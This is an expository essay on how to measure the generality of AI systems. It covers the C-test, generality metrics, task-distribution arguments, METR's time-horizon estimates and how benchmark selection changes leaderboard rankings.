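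These results show that bad machines exist, but not that using two ordinary programming languages would lead to different rankings of two AI systems by generality. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A tester could require that a machine have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. The formal view replaces many choices about tasks with one choice of machine, which is easier to declare in advance but can still decide the ranking.

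### Hernández-Orallo's C-test

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, is a practical test related to universal intelligence. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter.

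To make complexity computable, the test uses a measure by the mathematician Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length. A program that runs for too long can't be the simplest, so the search for the simplest one eventually ends. The test's makers also kept only series where one explanation is clearly simpler than the others, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less.

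Hernández-Orallo (2014) explains in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that the C-test has the same number of randomly drawn series at each level of difficulty. This keeps simple items from dominating the result, as they would if the weights halved with each extra bit of complexity. A tester can also see how an agent does at each level instead of getting one total.

The program that generates a letter series is also the solution to it, but in most tasks the two are different. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very complicated rules that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but easy. Hernández-Orallo therefore bases difficulty on the complexity of the simplest acceptable policy.

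*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) argues that neither Legg and Hutter nor Hernández-Orallo provided a concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. It offers small artificial worlds where difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the designers held out of training. This is a fair criticism of Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula, but Hernández-Orallo's C-test has computable items with explicit difficulties. The C-test's main limitation is that it covers only letter series, in which the agent never has to act on its surroundings. As recently as 2026, *Artificiality's First Exam* proposed an "LLM-referenced C-test".

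### Generality as reliability up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, distinguish capability from generality, which people usually conflate. *Capability* is how difficult the tasks are that an agent can do, and *generality* is how evenly it covers the tasks up to that difficulty. On this definition, an assistant that can do every simple task and nothing harder is perfectly general.

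Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent passes. Capability Ψ is the area under that curve. To calculate generality, a tester first finds the *spread* S:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. The spread is zero if the agent passes everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. These three imaginary agents, on difficulties from 0 to 10, all have the same capability:

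| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Passes half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and passes everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Unlike a generalizability coefficient or a general factor, this number doesn't depend on who else took the test, as long as difficulty comes from the tasks themselves and not from other agents' results.

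Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to results from 48 people and 12 computer programs on C-test letter series. Two programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had very high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard series but failed easy ones with a different kind of pattern, a specialisation that an average score hides.

The result depends on how the tester measures difficulty, much as the 2007 formula depends on the choice of reference machine. The researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When they rated flowers as difficult if the most similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they rated difficulty by the number of questions needed to identify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine. The metric also covers only the tasks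 in the test, so a person with high generality on letter series may not be general at other tasks.

### Majumdar's case that generality needs a distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) treats "AGI" as a relation between a system and a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a scoring rule and a resource budget. A system must meet nine conditions. The breadth condition requires at least a 1 − δ chance of a passing score on a task drawn from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate that the claim tolerates.

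Suppose a system does one task well and another badly. It meets the breadth condition if the distribution puts all the probability on the first task, and fails if it puts all of it on the second. Majumdar concludes that without a distribution, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false. The proof is simple and hard to dispute. It doesn't count against Legg and Hutter, who do give a distribution, but it means theirs is one option among many.

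Majumdar's theorem is weaker than his further claim that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy the property. The theorem requires moving more than δ of the probability onto a task that the system fails. If the claim tolerates 5% failures and the system currently has none, a tester would have to move more than 5% of the probability. If the system already fails 4% of tasks, moving about 1% would be enough. Only a system exactly at the limit would lose the property after an arbitrarily small change.

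The verdict can flip because it is a yes-or-no judgment, but the average score is much steadier. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability changes the average by at most 0.01. Small shifts therefore matter little when someone reports an average with its distribution, but someone who announces that a system has crossed a threshold should say by how much.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is meant to show that no system can be robust to every kind of change in its tasks. The robustness condition allows some failures, but the proof treats any loss of performance as a violation, so it works only if the condition allows none. He also argues that no computer program could certify AGI perfectly from a system's code. Even if that is right, testers can estimate a system's average performance from a sample of tasks without a perfect certificate.

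Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Majumdar. He treats sets of tests as points in a space and shows that a well-spread selection can represent a whole region if scores change smoothly between neighbouring points. Majumdar assumes that scores can drop sharply between them. The students who did well on one electric-circuit puzzle and badly on an almost identical one are a reason not to assume that scores change smoothly.

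### Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard's error bounds

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, Q. They say this approach doesn't require assuming that intelligence is a real trait inside the model, or that any fixed set of tasks will stay representative.

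The paper illustrates this with two engineers who build sports robots. One designs for handball and badminton only, and the robot fails at polo. The other designs for the average over all three sports and succeeds, because polo was already in Q. The example shows why it matters to declare the right universe, but it doesn't show how to find it.

Their mathematical argument is that testing on more tasks gives stronger guarantees. Suppose a tester draws n tasks from Q, with m items in each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their derivation limits the error to about

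1/√m + 1/√n

They then state a much smaller limit, 1/√(n × m), which doesn't follow. The two can be compared on the hypothetical tests of 3,000 items from the G study:

| | 6 families of 500 items | 60 families of 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m + 1/√n | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1/√(n × m) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These are loose upper limits, not estimates of the actual error. But the smaller limit is the same for both tests, even though the G study gave a much smaller error with sixty families. The G study's error can be right for a claim about the tasks in the test, but the 1/√n term remains for a claim about Q.

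Both limits also assume that the tasks are independent draws from Q. Benchmark makers rarely sample their tasks from a defined distribution, and related tasks, like the clustered questions Miller discusses, provide less information than the same number of independent tasks.

Dhar and colleagues also propose a measure of how evenly a model covers different difficulties. They attribute it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula is different. It measures how far a model's successes spread around their average difficulty, so it gives the same generality, 0.31, to an agent that passes everything up to difficulty 5 and to one that passes only harder tasks. An agent that can do only tasks of difficulty 5 to 6 gets 3.5, so the narrowest specialist scores as the most general.

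Part of their case for generality is that testers can include new tasks as they emerge. But the error bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the test, not to tasks that emerge later. If a fifth of next year's work is of a kind Q didn't include, a model's average on next year's work could be up to twenty points lower than its average on Q, even if the tester measured its average on Q perfectly.

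## The sceptical view: no list exists from which tasks can be drawn

A polling company can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand voters because it can draw them from an electoral register, where anyone listed might have been called. No such register exists for tasks. Syllabuses, occupational databases and taxonomies of abilities each cover part of what people might want done, but sceptics deny that anyone could extend them to everything that "general" seems to include. If the sceptics are right, a claim about "all tasks" has no defined population to sample from, and no formula for sampling error applies.

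The psychologist Jane Loevinger raised this objection to test theory in 1965. She allowed that a population may be infinite, but argued that it must be possible in principle to catalogue its members. The whole numbers can be catalogued by repeatedly adding one, but no rule generates every possible psychological test. People invent tests when they need them, so in Loevinger's view it makes no sense to call a handful of tests a random sample.

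If Loevinger was right, generalizability theory has a serious problem. The person-by-task component in the California data is supposed to describe a population of science tasks, but the formulas will produce a component from any five tasks, whether or not they came from a population. Majumdar makes a similar point about AI with a theorem that "this system is AGI" is undefined without a distribution of tasks.

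McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, thinks that much of test theory needs a universe of items, but gives examples where none exists. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, so there is no point in calculating how reliable it would be with ninety. Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough to treat as an endless supply of questions. If a test's makers have merely listed its items, nobody can say whether a new item belongs.

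Even with a clear rule for which items belong, writing items is different from drawing them at random. McDonald suspects that test writers use their best ideas first, so later items are weaker, fit the rule less clearly and start to form separate groups.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues applied the objection to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argued that no dataset can represent general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects the particular setting in which people made it. Researchers had nevertheless treated ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general ability.

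The serious difficulty with ImageNet is that nobody drew its photographs from a list of everything there is to see. Being finite doesn't by itself disqualify a dataset, because a poll of a thousand voters is finite too.

### Green emeralds and general ability

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to dispute the claim that a system which succeeds at law, mathematics and coding is obviously general, with or without a register. An emerald is "grue" if it is either green and examined before some future date, or blue and first examined after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions imply different colours for the next emerald after that date, and no number of emeralds examined earlier can show which is right.

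Nobody expects AI systems to change on a set date, but a set of test results can also fit several descriptions. Reynolds points out that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits "general ability". It also fits an ability limited to short tasks, familiar formats, material close to the training data, or work without tools or other people. For example:

| Task | If the system has general ability | If it is only good at short tasks with all the material supplied |
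|---|---|---|
| Bar exam question | Passes | Passes |
| Competition mathematics problem | Passes | Passes |
| Coding puzzle | Passes | Passes |
| Chemistry exam, added later | Passes | Passes |
| Month-long negotiation with a supplier | Passes | Probably fails |

Adding a chemistry exam makes the test broader but doesn't help an evaluator choose between the two descriptions. Suppose the evaluator thinks them equally likely, and each implies a 95% chance of passing an exam in any new subject. If the system passes ten more exams, the odds are still even. But if general ability implies a 90% chance of success in the negotiation and the narrower description implies 10%, one success there moves the odds to nine to one in favour of general ability.

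Goodman's puzzle applies to all reasoning from past cases, but it is a more serious problem for claims about AI systems. People have good reasons to think that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when someone first looks at it, whereas they have good reasons to think that an AI system's performance depends on the kind of task, as GPT-5's very different results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index showed.

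Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions with a record of successful predictions, which "green" has and "grue" doesn't. Reynolds doesn't rely on any single criterion. An evaluator should state which untested cases the claim covers, then look for evidence that could distinguish that claim from rival claims. The evaluator could sample the target cases directly or change a feature that might matter, such as task length. Correlations between domains, like those behind the general factor, are better evidence than a count of domains, but Reynolds notes that they describe only the systems and tests in the study.

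### Adding scores, trading them off and projecting from them

An evaluator who adds domain scores assumes that they share a scale. But a five-point gain in law may reflect much more or much less progress than a five-point gain in mathematics. Equal weights don't solve this, because a domain where scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. If law scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, mathematics scores have one of 10, and the two are uncorrelated, mathematics accounts for 96% of the variance in an equally weighted total.

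A total also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. This may be acceptable in an index that only describes performance, but a law firm won't accept it, because a system's skill at arithmetic doesn't fix an invented citation.

Reynolds uses *projecting* for extending a result to unobserved cases. Everyone might agree on a total's scale and trade-offs, and it could still project poorly to tasks outside the test. Conversely, the score on Cronbach and Meehl's block test might predict job performance even if nobody can say what ability it measures. So debates about the right weights for an index can't settle whether the index is evidence of generality.

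### Why two sound studies may not join

People often support a claim of generality by combining several studies. For example, one study might show that a model reasons well about law, and another that lawyers catch its mistakes. Reynolds argues that both studies can be right while the combined conclusion is wrong, and describes two ways this can happen.

Separate studies can leave part of a task untested. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for documents itself. Both results could hold even if a fifth of the finished memos were defective because the application had missed an important case. The first study didn't test searching, and the second counted only invented citations.

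Something similar has happened in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers on more than 60%.

In the second, the studies cover the same systems, requests and defects, but the average from one of them hides a difference that matters. Two systems draft 100 memos each. The high-scoring system's rare mistakes are mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the low-scoring system's are mostly invented citations, which any reviewer can catch. These figures are illustrative:

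| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 5 | 40 |
| Defective memos after review | 5 | 0 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems gives the predictions in the last row, which put the systems in the wrong order. The correct calculation is

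P(defect after review | system) = P(defective draft | system) × P(reviewers miss it | defective draft, system)

and the average catch rate leaves the system out of the last term. This is an interaction like the ones in a G study, but it appears only when someone combines the studies.

Reynolds also warns against treating a local test as confirmation of a benchmark. If a law firm tests the finished memos and finds them good, it no longer needs the benchmark to justify using the application, because its own result is better evidence for that decision. But that result is no evidence that the model is good at law in general.

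### Measuring without a random sample

Rejecting universes altogether leads to what McDonald calls "a vicious particularism", in which adding or removing one item changes what a test measures. Two arithmetic tests with different sums would then have nothing in common, and a teacher couldn't say that a pupil had improved at arithmetic between them.

McDonald's own approach doesn't require the tested items to be a representative sample. It assumes that every item in the universe reflects one common factor, plus something specific to that item. The reliability coefficient, omega, is then

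ω = λ² / (λ² + ψ/m)

where λ is the items' average loading on the factor, ψ is the average variance specific to an item, and m is the number of items. Four items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have an average loading of 0.75 and an average specific variance of 0.425, so omega is 0.84. That is the squared correlation between a person's score on the four items and their average over the whole universe.

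A tester can check whether the four items fit one factor, which is better than assuming a random draw. But nobody can check items that haven't been written, so if the universe is "all tasks", the coefficient still depends on the assumption that the sceptic disputes.

Testers seldom sample at random from the universe they care about. They standardise conditions such as the time limit and format, and so sample from a narrower universe. In *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982), Michael Kane treated this as a source of systematic error, because a person's average score in the narrow universe may differ from their average in the wide one. Adding more items of the standard kind doesn't reduce that error.

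Suppose a standard coding test has a reliability of 0.95, and true scores on it correlate at 0.6 with skill at programming work. Observed scores will then correlate with that skill at √0.95 × 0.6, or 0.58. Making the test much longer, so that its reliability reaches 0.99, would raise the correlation only to 0.60. The tester would learn more by having some of the systems do real programming work and comparing the results.

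That comparison requires only some tasks that clearly belong to the wider universe and differ from the standard test, not a catalogue of all programming work. If systems do much worse on those tasks, the tester knows that the standard test is unrepresentative. If they do equally well, the evidence that the test is representative is weaker, because the tester may have chosen the wrong tasks.

### Cornfield and Tukey's bridge

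Statisticians had already worked out how far a calculation can support a conclusion. The model for the analysis of variance in Cornfield and Tukey's *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (1956) requires assumptions about how investigators select experimental conditions, not about how the things they test behave. *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (Jessica, 2024) quotes their example of a geneticist who experiments on fruit flies of one race. The statistical conclusion covers only that race, but the geneticist will usually extend it to the whole species, all fruit flies or an even larger group of insects, and Cornfield and Tukey think this is often wise.

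They compare the inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics supports the span to the island, and knowledge of the subject supports the span from there to the far bank. In AI testing, the tested tasks are the near bank, other tasks like them are the island, and everything that "general" might cover is the far bank.

An investigator can treat the six task families in the imaginary test as random instead of fixed. This brings the statistical conclusion much closer to the general claim, but makes the standard error about twelve times as large. Cornfield and Tukey say that this exchange may often be worthwhile, especially when the non-statistical argument for the rest of the generalisation is weak.

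This partly answers Loevinger, because the statistics no longer have to support a claim about "all tasks". The rest of the argument depends on facts about AI systems that evaluators can study and get wrong, such as whether systems that fix bugs in public code also do well on private code.

One commenter on Jessica's post doubts that the first span is ever purely statistical, since most analyses already depend on knowledge of the subject. In AI testing, someone has to judge which tasks count as "like these". Another commenter describes psychologists who drew broad conclusions from small experiments and then, when the results failed to replicate, stressed how narrow the original conditions had been. An AI company could do the same by announcing a general system, then pointing to the limits of its benchmarks when the system fails at a customer's work.

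That commenter proposes estimating how results vary with the person, the situation and the time, and then adjusting for the mix of these in the target population. If a system passes 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, and three-quarters of a job's tasks are long, its expected pass rate on the job is 50%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well length was chosen as the feature to adjust for.

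### Universes that a rule can generate

Some universes do meet Loevinger's condition. In separate 1968 publications, Wells Hively and H. G. Osburn described *item forms*, which are templates with blanks and a rule for what can go in each blank. *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (Hively, Patterson and Page, 1968) applied the approach to arithmetic.

One form might be "subtract a one-digit number from a two-digit number with a smaller last digit", so that the pupil has to borrow, as in 42 − 7 but not 48 − 7. The subtracted number can be anything from 1 to 9, which allows 45 pairs of final digits, and there are nine possible tens digits, so the universe has exactly 405 items. A tester can draw a literally random sample of twenty, and if a pupil gets eighteen right, the estimate for all 405 is 90%, with a standard error of about seven points.

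Someone has to write the rule, though, and these 405 items can't show whether the pupil would know when to subtract in a shop. Publishing the rule is a bigger problem with AI than with schoolchildren, because a developer can use it to generate unlimited practice. The formal view has the widest rule, which generates every computable environment but gives almost no weight to the ones people care about.

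A list can define a population of tasks when no rule can, as O\*NET does for paid work. So if Loevinger argued that test items never belong to a definite population, she was too pessimistic, but nobody has answered that argument for tasks in general.

### A claim that could turn out false

As an example, Reynolds replaces the vague claim "legal capability transfers to practice" with one that a test could contradict. Slightly simplified, the new claim is that fewer than 3% of an application's memos on termination clauses in Ontario will contain a substantive defect after lawyers have reviewed them.

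Under the written rule of admission, a request counts only if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and facts of employment, and asks whether a termination clause is enforceable. Requests that raise a new constitutional issue are excluded. The application, including its model, database and instructions, also has to stay the same. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, a cited passage doesn't support the point, or a controlling authority is missing. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before the application writes anything.

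The claim counts as supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no citation that leads nowhere survives review. It is false if the lower bound is above 3% or if such a citation does survive. Otherwise the question stays open. Reynolds invents results for the termination clauses and for a second kind of request, about how much notice a dismissed employee should get:

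| Requests | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | Upper, 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | Upper, 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 18 of 200 | Lower, 5.90% | False |

The vague claim would fit all three rows, since anyone could cite the first as a success and explain away the third. The bounded claim also requires enough evidence. Even if it found no defects, the firm would need to check 99 memos to put the upper bound on the defect rate below 3%.

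Reynolds admits that an evaluator can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. Writing the rule before seeing the results makes this harder, but evaluators can still choose an easy universe from the start, so readers must still judge whether the claim is wide enough to matter.

A bounded claim can still cover many tasks. "This system can do most digital office work" would qualify if a tester drew tasks at random from O\*NET's list on a stated date, kept those that met a written definition of digital, and had professionals judge the results against a fixed standard. Preparing the files and instructions for each task would take a lot of work, and the result would cover only tasks on that date's list. But if the system passed 40% of a large sample, the claim would be false. If someone calls a system "general" without a rule for which tasks count, no result can refute the claim,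 because they can always say that the failed tasks weren't the kind they meant.

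## Where the choice of tasks changed the conclusion

A tester can find out how much a conclusion depends on the choice of tasks by giving the same systems different tasks, or by recalculating an index without some of its benchmarks. Researchers have done this with several well-known measures of AI progress. One of the most influential is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR.

### How METR computes a time horizon

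A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR points out that systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours.

METR first needs a human time for every task. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). For 29% of the tasks this gave no usable time, so METR used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each system then tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each system, METR fits a curve that is equivalent to

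P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks shorter than four minutes, although its 50% horizon is still one hour.

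The tasks fall into about eighty families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a family of one. To compute the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, which in G study terms means treating task families as random.

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the system's average success rate, over all tasks of that length in the distribution, is one half. The same system can have different horizons on different distributions. But nine months after METR's original paper came out, one of its main authors wrote for METR that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined".

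The original tasks were mostly software and research work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A system with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks.

Even within software, the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks, letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

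### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, revising 53 and leaving 102 unchanged. It then retested some of the same models, as *Time Horizon 1.1* explains. The table gives the old and new horizons, in minutes, for the seven models that have both in METR's comparison.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
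| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the later GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, and the other is just outside. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so this agreement is only limited reassurance.

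The new suite also changed the estimated rate of progress. Using only models from 2023 onwards, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which is 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

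METR had also changed its testing software, but when it ran three models on the new suite with the old and new software, the horizons were almost the same. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria".

In a research note from March 2026, METR compared the uncertainty from the choice of tasks with the effect of analysing the same results differently. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% time horizon by up to 35%. The choice of tasks often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the note's author considers it the most important source of uncertainty.

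A model's ability is hard to separate from the choice of tasks when the model is near the end of the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. It had also failed a few very short tasks. In one reanalysis, changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its horizon to 9 hours. The original curve of success rate against task length had to be shallow to allow for the failures on easy tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Adding more long tasks to the suite would reduce this effect.

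The factor of two also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. Horizons were far shorter for work such as using a computer by sight.

Errors in the estimates of how long people take affect the trend less than changes to the tasks do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the assumptions about human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as individual people differ from one another.

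### Harder tasks and tasks that need judgment

The larger suite still had few tasks that the best models failed, so METR built another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between the 131 and 89 days from the January suite. Rapid exponential growth on software therefore held up on a third set of tasks.

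The levels don't match as well. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from March had doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in November would have reached more than 50 hours. The models, dates and tasks all differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the new suite. The 12-hour figure may also have been too high. Subtracting one suite's horizon from another's is therefore a poor way to measure progress over those eight months.

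METR also tested models on work that a program can't mark. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but that they usually match or beat skilled people only on the coding and optimisation tasks. Someone who asked how close AI is to doing AI research would get a much more confident answer from the coding and optimisation tasks than from the hard-to-score ones.

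The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for mechanical marking, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the companies may measure the length of a task differently. But differences in method would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap, so at least some of it probably comes from the tasks.

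### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The company Hugging Face ranked more than 4,000 openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. They were IFEval (following instructions), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks), the hardest level of MATH, GPQA (science questions), MuSR (reasoning about stories and similar texts) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge). Nobody drew the six from a larger list. Hardy and colleagues describe them as widely used and relatively objective to score.

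In their variance decomposition, differences between benchmarks accounted for about 43% of the variance, the contributor who submitted the model for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2%, and how its makers had tuned it for use for 1.9%. The contributor's share isn't random, because contributors differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods. When architectures are compared, one may therefore come out best partly because the best contributors prefer it.

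The 43% is mostly due to some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't change the models' ranking when they all take the same six benchmarks. The ranking depends on interactions between the benchmark and the kind of model, and the six such interactions in the study account for about 15% of the variance. The residual is another 15%. Some of it must come from interactions between benchmarks and individual models, because the analysis grouped models by contributor, architecture and tuning without a separate term for each model.

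Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models in another way. They assumed that a model's chance of answering an item correctly depends on a general factor (g), an ability specific to the benchmark (s), and the item's difficulty (b):

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a₁g + a₂s − b)])

The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how much the item depends on each ability. The study estimated g for every model, accounting for its size, tuning and contributor, and compared the ranking by g with the leaderboard's.

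The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Both rankings used the same tasks, so the order changed because of how the analysis counts them. Ranking by g ignores strengths that show up on only one benchmark. For example, tuning a model to follow instructions strongly raised the ability specific to IFEval, which helps its leaderboard average but not its g. Hardy and colleagues describe the change at the top as sensitivity to noise. That is right for measuring general ability, but a company that wants a model to follow instructions has no reason to prefer the ranking by g.

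### The benchmark lottery

In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues named this general problem in machine learning the "benchmark lottery". A method may look better than its rivals mainly because of which benchmarks researchers used to compare them.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard by changing which of the six benchmarks counted, for 4,576 models.

| Benchmarks kept | Kendall's τ with the full ranking | Share of pairs in the same order |
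|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 97% |
| The four that best reproduce the full ranking | 0.943 | 97% |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR | 0.837 | 92% |
| The four that reproduce it worst | 0.764 | 88% |

Even the worst choice of four benchmarks left most pairs of models in the same order, so the ranking still roughly separated strong models from weak ones. The top of the ranking was much less stable. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and almost a third of the models moved by more than 100 places. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

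MMLU-Pro also seemed the safest benchmark to remove, because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those on BBH and so added almost no new information. But including both gave double weight to whatever they have in common, and that was evidently why the leader ranked first.

Changing the weights had a similar effect. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every set equally likely. The leader lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of these sets were extreme, with the heaviest benchmark getting about 41% of the weight on average. When the weights were kept close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of the draws. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

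They also measured how many independent things a set of benchmarks measures, which they call its *effective dimensionality*:

ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is principal component i's share of the variance. ED is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 6 if six components account for equal shares. On the leaderboard, the first component accounts for about 76%. If the other five split the rest equally, ED would be about 1.7, close to the value Sha and Zhao report. So the six benchmarks distinguish these models in fewer than two independent ways. A benchmark for calling software functions had an ED of only 1.5 despite its twenty categories, because models that did well in one category generally did well in the others. Like a general factor, ED describes only the differences between current models.

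The group of models matters as well. Across all 4,576, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was about 0.5, partly because larger models tend to do better on both. Among 188 mostly well-known models, it was −0.64. If two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no positive weighting gives a total that correlates with both by more than

√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

The value is 0.87 for the full set and 0.42 for the 188. A buyer choosing among a few similar models is in the second situation, where the average of the two scores is a poor guide to either one.

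The ranking of the current leading models also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

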